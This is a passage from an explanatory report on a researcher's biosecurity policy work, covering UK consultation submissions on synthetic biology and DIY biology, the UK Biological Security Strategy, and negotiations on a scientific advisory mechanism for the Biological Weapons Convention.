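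For gene drives, the three authors recommended studying the short-term and long-term effects on public health before any release. Removing one species might make room for a more dangerous one, and an altered population might cross into a neighbouring country. They also asked the government to:

- check which existing laws already cover synthetic biology, since the United States uses its chemicals laws and the EU its rules on genetically modified organisms
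- consult expert panels that range from the basic sciences to the social sciences
- introduce synthetic organisms in small steps, with close monitoring and specific rules for each type
- prepare a plan for accidental releases
- involve the public and anyone a project might affect, to avoid the distrust that greeted genetically modified crops.

These requests are reasonable, but the authors grouped them by theme without ranking them or indicating what any would cost. The 2021 guide tells researchers to find out what officials need, and here the officials had put it in writing. Even a rough order would have helped. For example, a plan for accidental releases could have come first because it requires no new science, while reliable kill switches depend on techniques that still need work.

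The answer to the other question is also uneven. It lists four risks to conservation but only one of deliberate harm to health, the creation of a dangerous organism such as a virus that targets a particular population. It does not separate present risks from those five years away, and its investment figures are from 2018 and earlier. It also leaves out AI, which other respondents described as a field that was converging with the life sciences and in which people needed more training about misuse.

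Rios Rojas's concern with inequality appears in the list of risks. One is that if economies come to rely on biological raw materials, this could be particularly hard on low-income tropical countries that supply them. None of the eleven recommendations deals with this risk.

### Biology outside institutions

A condition on research grants affects only people who apply for them. *Submission of Evidence for the UK's Biological Security Strategy* (Zulkefli, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a separate submission to the same consultation, discusses some of those who don't. Rios Rojas was the last of its eight authors. The submission covers do-it-yourself biology, in which people carry out experiments outside traditional research institutions, and reports more than 160 active groups worldwide, with thousands of members from many backgrounds.

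Zulkefli and colleagues see benefits in the do-it-yourself biology movement, which gives people a way into science and helps start biotechnology companies. During the pandemic, its members shared data and designs with professional scientists. But the movement is also open, fast-changing and relatively unregulated, which creates safety and security risks. They propose that governments and universities develop rules together with the do-it-yourself biologists and adapt them to local conditions.

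The argument for writing rules jointly with amateurs is that they know what happens in their own laboratories and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. The weakness is that someone who wants to make a weapon won't take part. Joint rules could reduce accidents and make it easier for members to report a worrying newcomer, but they cannot replace controls on dangerous materials.

The UK government's summary of the responses (2022) presents do-it-yourself biology mainly as a source of risk, listing it among the reasons respondents gave for stronger laboratory standards. The summary combines many submissions, so this doesn't mean that anyone rejected the argument of Zulkefli and colleagues, but it does show how easily a summary for ministers can leave out half of a balanced argument.

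### What the UK government did next

The UK government published its *UK Biological Security Strategy* in June 2023, followed by progress reports in 2025 (*UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report*) and 2026 (*UK Biological Security Strategy*). The table lists five of the requests in the synthetic biology evidence alongside the closest measures in these three documents.

| Request in 2022 | Closest measure in the 2023 strategy | Later steps |
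|---|---|---|
| Containment as a condition of funding | Work with funders so that security concerns continue to count in their decisions | Revised statement by UKRI, the main public research funder, on research open to misuse (2026) |
| Review of existing law | A promise to keep all measures under review | Plans to look at options for new legislation (2026) |
| Mixed expert panels | A Biosecurity Leadership Council for dialogue with industry | Renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, with members from industry, academia and think tanks; six meetings by July 2025 |
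| Plans for accidental release | Tested response plans for a range of biological threats | More planning for catastrophic biological risks, and contingency plans for pests and invasive species (2025) |
| Public participation | A public information campaign | A survey of 3,000 adults about engineering biology (2025); help with an OECD recommendation that covers participation (2026) |

Some of these matches are weak. A government can use an information campaign to explain its views and a survey to learn the public's, but neither gives the public a part in decisions. The OECD recommendation comes closer. The plans for invasive species deal with existing animals and plants, whereas the 2022 evidence was about engineered organisms that escape.

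In other cases the government was already taking the steps recommended in the 2022 evidence, so the evidence can't have caused them. The government promised that security concerns would "continue" to count in funding decisions. The strategy's closest measure to the cautious release of synthetic organisms is the enforcement of 2014 regulations that require risk assessments for work with genetically modified organisms.

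The advisory panel is the best match. On its recommendation, the government issued voluntary guidance to sellers and buyers of made-to-order DNA on screening orders for misuse. Officials are now considering whether to make it compulsory. The guidance is probably the government's most important action against the misuse of synthetic biology since 2023, but Rios Rojas, Petrovan and Sutherland had not asked for it. They also had not discussed the combination of AI and biology, and by July 2026 the government was considering new laws on it.

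Even a close match would not prove influence, because the government received 61 responses, representing 118 individuals and organisations, and described them as one of several sources of information. Officials also kept consulting outside experts after the call closed. CSER researchers were involved in at least three of the responses. The third, *Submission of Evidence to the UK Biosecurity Strategy Call for Evidence* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022), proposed a central body to organise biosecurity. Petrovan and Sutherland co-wrote that one too.

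The strategy strengthened central leadership, with a dedicated minister and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office. Rose, Nelson and colleagues, including Sundaram and Hobson, welcomed the commitment to formal leadership. The government had itself asked in the call whether one person or body should be accountable for all biological threats, and 31% of respondents supported the idea. Hobson and colleagues may have contributed to the change, or officials may have favoured it from the start.

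Better evidence of influence would be a draft of the strategy that changed after officials had read a submission, or an internal note that names the submission as the reason for a decision. Weaker but still useful evidence would be an invitation to the authors to explain a proposal, or the adoption of an idea that only one submission contained. Adoption of built-in self-destruct mechanisms might have been such evidence, but they do not appear among the strategy's commitments on responsible innovation, the part closest to the subject. Researchers may be able to obtain some of the internal records, since the government warned respondents that it might have to release their submissions under the Freedom of Information Act. The same law would let a researcher request officials' analysis of the submissions.

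## Science diplomacy and the Biological Weapons Convention

Rios Rojas argued for science diplomacy at a training course in Trieste, Italy, in March 2024. "We need to understand global priorities or even local priorities," she said, so that scientists can see how their research fits into an existing problem. She also said they should be able to explain complex findings to policymakers and citizens, which should help make science an important part of policymaking. The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), which supports research in developing countries, published her remarks in its article *Biosecurity*.

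Much of this is also in the 2021 guide, but the audience was different. Researchers at CSER had contacts in the Cabinet Office, while the participants in Trieste worked at institutes in countries such as Burkina Faso, Malawi and Uzbekistan. More than 850 people applied, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies that helped run the course. The organisers selected 16.

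It is unclear how many people attended the course. TWAS counts 18 early-career researchers, while UNODA's *Experts from developing countries gather in Trieste to learn about science diplomacy* (2024) reports 14 experts, most of them mid-career. Both are almost certainly describing the same course, because their lists of countries match except for Bangladesh, which appears on only one. UNODA dates the course to 4–8 March.

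On the first day, the participants acted out a dispute over the smuggling of pangolins, a protected species, and needed DNA evidence to do so. On the second, the Implementation Support Unit led an exercise on an outbreak of unknown origin. The treaty covers only deliberate attacks, so the response to a virus that jumped from an animal or escaped in a laboratory accident falls outside it. A scientific finding about the origin can therefore determine which rules apply. The participants then spent three days in a laboratory learning to detect viruses.

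The number of applicants shows that scientists want this training, but neither TWAS nor UNODA reports whether anyone who took the course later advised a government.

### What the Implementation Support Unit can do

BWC members created the unit in 2006 and fund it themselves. It opened in August 2007 with three professional officers. According to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007), much of its work is helping member states communicate with each other and, "upon request", putting them in touch with scientific bodies. The unit therefore has no general authority to tell governments what the science implies.

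In her November 2024 slides, Rios Rojas compared the size of her unit's staff with those of the organisations responsible for nuclear safeguards, the nuclear test ban and chemical weapons, on a chart with a scale up to 3,000. She said such bodies enforce treaties and conduct inspections, which her unit cannot do. The treaty's entire annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to the booklet *Biological Weapons Convention*.

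Most of the unit's work at meetings is practical. At the August 2026 session of the working group negotiating changes to the treaty, it circulated new drafts overnight and worked out how much of the text delegations had agreed. It also ran a sponsorship programme that brought 33 experts from developing countries to the session. Richard Guthrie, who has covered the treaty's meetings since 2006, gives these details in his daily reports for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

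Donors pay for much of the rest. Norway and Finland funded the Trieste course, and the European Union has given over €14 million, mostly for work in developing countries, according to UNODA's *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*. This lets a small unit do more than its budget would allow, but it also makes the amount of training depend on what a few governments will fund.

At the UN forum in 2021, Rios Rojas told governments what CSER wanted them to do. Her role changed when she joined the unit. In the 2024 slides, she wrote that "decisions now rest in the hands of State Parties" and that many of them saw a scientific advisory mechanism as essential.

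She openly supported the mechanism, calling it "a critical first step towards a new vision for the BWC". The slides list inspections and real-time information-sharing between members among the steps that might follow, but these are unattributed suggestions, so it would be wrong to quote her as calling for inspections.

### How scientific advice reaches the treaty

Scientific advice has reached the BWC mainly through occasional expert panels, scientists who attend meetings and papers that governments choose to submit. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, reports that only twelve states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the review conferences of 2016 and 2022. The working group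 had received eight more since August 2023, from five states.

Few of the convention's 187 members contribute, so most delegations learn about new developments from other governments, which have their own interests. This is the best evidence for Rios Rojas's argument that a mechanism would particularly help states that cannot monitor the science themselves.

#### The trial in Trieste

A week before the course, the InterAcademy Partnership, working with the US National Academies, tried out an advisory body in the same city. The Partnership's report, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024), describes a two-stage test modelled on a design that BWC members were considering. The first stage, an online meeting in November 2023, was meant to narrow the questions and imitated an open-ended working group, although it was by invitation only. A smaller group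 of 38 participants from 32 countries met on 27–28 February 2024 to discuss those questions.

The test topic was AI. After three briefings, the participants split into two groups to consider how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation. They thought large language models and biological design tools were highly relevant to the treaty, and that protein design software needed attention soon because it could help make medicines or toxins. But AI produces only digital designs, and turning a design into a weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. The participants knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI.

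They also listed ways in which AI could help the treaty, such as screening orders for made-to-order DNA, giving early warning of disease and checking whether states comply. They recorded worries that too much regulation might hamper the research that protects people from disease, and that restricting access to the tools might keep poorer countries from benefiting.

Some of the group's conclusions soon became outdated. In February 2024, it noted that protein design tools did not yet extend to systems as complex as viruses. By August 2026, the chair of the working group, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, was citing recent reports of AI being used to design viruses not previously seen in nature. This is a good argument for a permanent body, because a single report cannot stay current. The participants had suggested making AI a standing item on such a body's agenda.

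The trial showed that scientists from many countries could hold a useful discussion in this format. The organisers chose the participants, who spoke under the Chatham House rule and did not try to agree on recommendations. The trial therefore did not test the harder part of a real body's job, which would be to tell governments things that some of them might not want to hear.

#### Briefs for diplomats

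The unit also runs online briefings with UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* describes them as a way of "fostering science diplomacy". They are meant to turn technical trends into policy options and support the diplomats who lead the working group's talks on science.

Rios Rojas moderated the briefing of 26 November 2025 on AI tools for biological design. The four speakers came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), RAND Europe, SynBio Africa and University College Cork, according to UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025). They discussed what the tools could do, how people might misuse them and how governments were responding, and then gave recommendations. The recommendations were the speakers' own, and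 moderating the event does not show that Rios Rojas shares them.

The ninety-minute briefing took place shortly before the working group's December session. By the standard of the 2021 guide, this was late for delegations that needed to consult their capitals, but it left them more time before the 2026 sessions.

### The proposed advisory mechanism

The mechanism under negotiation has two main parts, which Forman and colleagues describe as follows:

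- **A Review Group**, open to scientists from every member state, would examine developments and contribute information.
- **A Reporting Committee** of up to 25 people, drawn from the Review Group, would combine this material into a report and develop recommendations.

Temporary working groups could bring in outside specialists on a particular topic. Member states would pay for the mechanism through their regular contributions, with voluntary donations on top. Each review conference would decide whether to renew the mechanism's mandate.

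The design is a compromise. Every country wants a seat, especially those with few scientists of their own, but a meeting open to 187 states would struggle to write a report. The risk is that the committee does the real work and the larger group becomes a formality, so much depends on who gets onto the committee.

On 20–21 August 2026, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two discussions alongside the working group's session, the first about the mechanism's design. According to UNIDIR (2026), speakers described the scientific board of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban, whose 25 members serve as individuals rather than representing their governments. Their terms rotate, and an informal balance of regions and sexes helps keep the board legitimate.

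The speakers also thought that an advisory body could legitimately record dissenting views in its final report, and that doing so was often more useful. Forman and colleagues put more weight on agreement, writing that governments see independent, consensus-based advice as highly credible. The two positions are compatible if the body states what its members agree on and sets out their disagreements separately. Recording disagreement is better than using bland wording that everyone can sign, because a diplomat who later discovers a hidden disagreement will trust the next report less.

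The last lesson came from speakers with experience of the UN Secretary-General's scientific board, who recommended short, accessible briefs and informal meetings with diplomats. This matches the 2021 guide's advice, and it matters more in Geneva, where several delegations to the August session had only one person available most of the time.

The second discussion dealt with practical tools, some of which use AI. RAND has a scale for grading the risks of AI-enabled biological tools, so that governments can focus on the most dangerous ones without restricting the rest. Researchers in Hamburg are testing whether AI can detect that a factory has swapped one bacterial strain for another, without exposing the details of the company's process. The research is at an early stage, but if it works, it might ease one difficulty in checking compliance.

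### The state of the negotiations

The members set up the working group at their 2022 review conference to recommend ways to strengthen the treaty. One of its tasks is a mechanism for scientific advice, which is linked to another for international cooperation and assistance. The group can adopt its report only by consensus, a rule set out in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

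By the end of the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks. The science part had progressed well. Delegations settled that the Review Group would report every year and that each review conference would receive a compilation covering five years, and they agreed on how to fill vacancies on the Reporting Committee.

That percentage is less reassuring than it looks because it measures the amount of text, not how hard the rest will be to settle. Agreement on any paragraph is also provisional until states accept the whole report. On the first day in August, some delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The next day, Meyer asked for compromises and said, according to a United Nations transcript, "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants."

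The group had not yet agreed on its report when its tenth and last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The session was due to end on 11 December. António Guterres urged delegations to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms "the people and resources they need to succeed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

The next review conference is due in 2027. The members had not yet fixed its dates and were expected to do so at their annual meeting on 14–16 December. Meyer has suggested that the working group look for decisions the conference could put into effect immediately, since the following one is not until 2032.

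Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process risked "imploding" and that years of work might have been in vain. Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for another four years of talks. Individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, an obvious choice.

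### Whether the obstacle is scientific

In her 2024 slides, Rios Rojas attributes delays in reaching consensus to a lack of timely scientific advice. The treaty's recent history suggests that politics has been the greater obstacle. Since the 2022 conference, Russia has objected to the terms on which observers may attend the annual meetings, a dispute that no finding in biology would settle. This objection has prevented members from adopting rules of procedure, and so from holding a substantive meeting (CBW Events, 2025).

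The same is true of the argument over exports. Some countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological materials or equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. A scientist can tell both sides whether a fermenter has a plausible peaceful use, but that doesn't settle who should decide whether to export it. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes the export question as still deeply contested after the August session.

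Forman and colleagues largely accept this. They call the BWC a political agreement and write that its members' deliberations "are not about science". They base their case for the mechanism on what states can do at home. They cite a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of dual-use research of concern. A government could use good advice to write oversight rules without waiting for a decision in Geneva.

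This argument is stronger than the one about delays, but it has a weakness, which Forman and colleagues also acknowledge. Advisory bodies of this kind are often little known in national capitals, so diplomats have to take the advice home. For many countries, the mechanism would need the kind of domestic contacts that the Trieste course was meant to help scientists develop.

#### Consensus

The consensus rule lets a few states block what nearly all the others want. CBW Events (2026) reports that delegates at the February 2026 session raised the concern that the rule amounts to a veto. In recent sessions, Iran and Russia had objected to the general direction of the draft report, which the vast majority of delegations supported. In August, however, the United States was the only state that declined to join a consensus on wording about the geographical and gender balance of the experts.

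One reason to keep the consensus rule is that states carry out the treaty through their own laws, and an outvoted government may not enforce the result. Scientific advice does not remove the veto, but a permanent body could reduce the problem, because its experts could publish an assessment every year whether or not governments had agreed how to respond. That would depend on how far the consensus rule applied inside the new bodies, one of the questions Meyer set aside in August because views were so far apart.

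#### Trust between laboratories

In *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) also want an advisory mechanism, but as one of four priorities, alongside a sense of responsibility among scientists, training and better communication. They argue that cooperation between laboratories builds the trust that the treaty lacks.

Their main example is Kenya. To reassure one another, BWC members are supposed to report regularly on relevant activities, such as work in high-security laboratories. With technical support from South Africa and Switzerland, Kenya for the first time involved scientists and laboratory managers, from 37 institutions, in preparing its report. The Implementation Support Unit helped with a national workshop. Saric and colleagues say Kenya and South Africa inspired Botswana, which submitted its first report in 2022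 and now mentors its neighbours.

This example is useful because it concerns something governments did and required no change to the treaty. But Saric and colleagues describe work in which some of them took part. Forman and Invernizzi also had roles in the 2024 trial, so much of the published case for the mechanism comes from people who helped develop it. Increased reporting in East and Southern Africa also does not show that cooperation can soften the positions of Russia, Iran or the United States.

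Disinformation can also target scientific cooperation. Saric and colleagues report that Russian disinformation has portrayed public and animal health laboratories, including ones that received foreign help with biosecurity, as sites of military research. They call for better communication and for efforts to counter disinformation. That may persuade the public in the countries concerned, but probably not a government that is spreading the claim deliberately.

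#### Biology outside institutions

Namdeo and Zhang (2024), in *Rethinking science diplomacy and global biosecurity*, point to a different limit, which is that some advanced biology takes place outside conventional institutions, and so outside the rules written for them. They call this "science at large". Falling costs have made it easier. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $525 in 2022. Since 2017, several international groups of amateurs have organised their own gene therapy trials, some against regulators' warnings.

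A treaty between states reaches such people only through national laws, which many countries lack. The Trieste course also had limited reach among them, since most participants represented national research or academic institutes. Rios Rojas knows this problem from co-writing the 2022 submission to the UK government on do-it-yourself biology.

Namdeo and Zhang still think that diplomacy can help, especially through unofficial channels. In July 2022, one of them attended a meeting on how to manage the risks of engineered organisms outside containment. The foundation behind iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition, organised it. Meetings like this can spread norms among people whom governments would not send to official talks in Geneva. However, they cannot stop someone determined to do harm, and their organisers cannot enforce what the participants agree.

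The proposed mechanism could include some of these people. States would nominate its regular experts, probably from universities and government laboratories, but the temporary working groups could invite a community biologist or someone from a DNA synthesis company.
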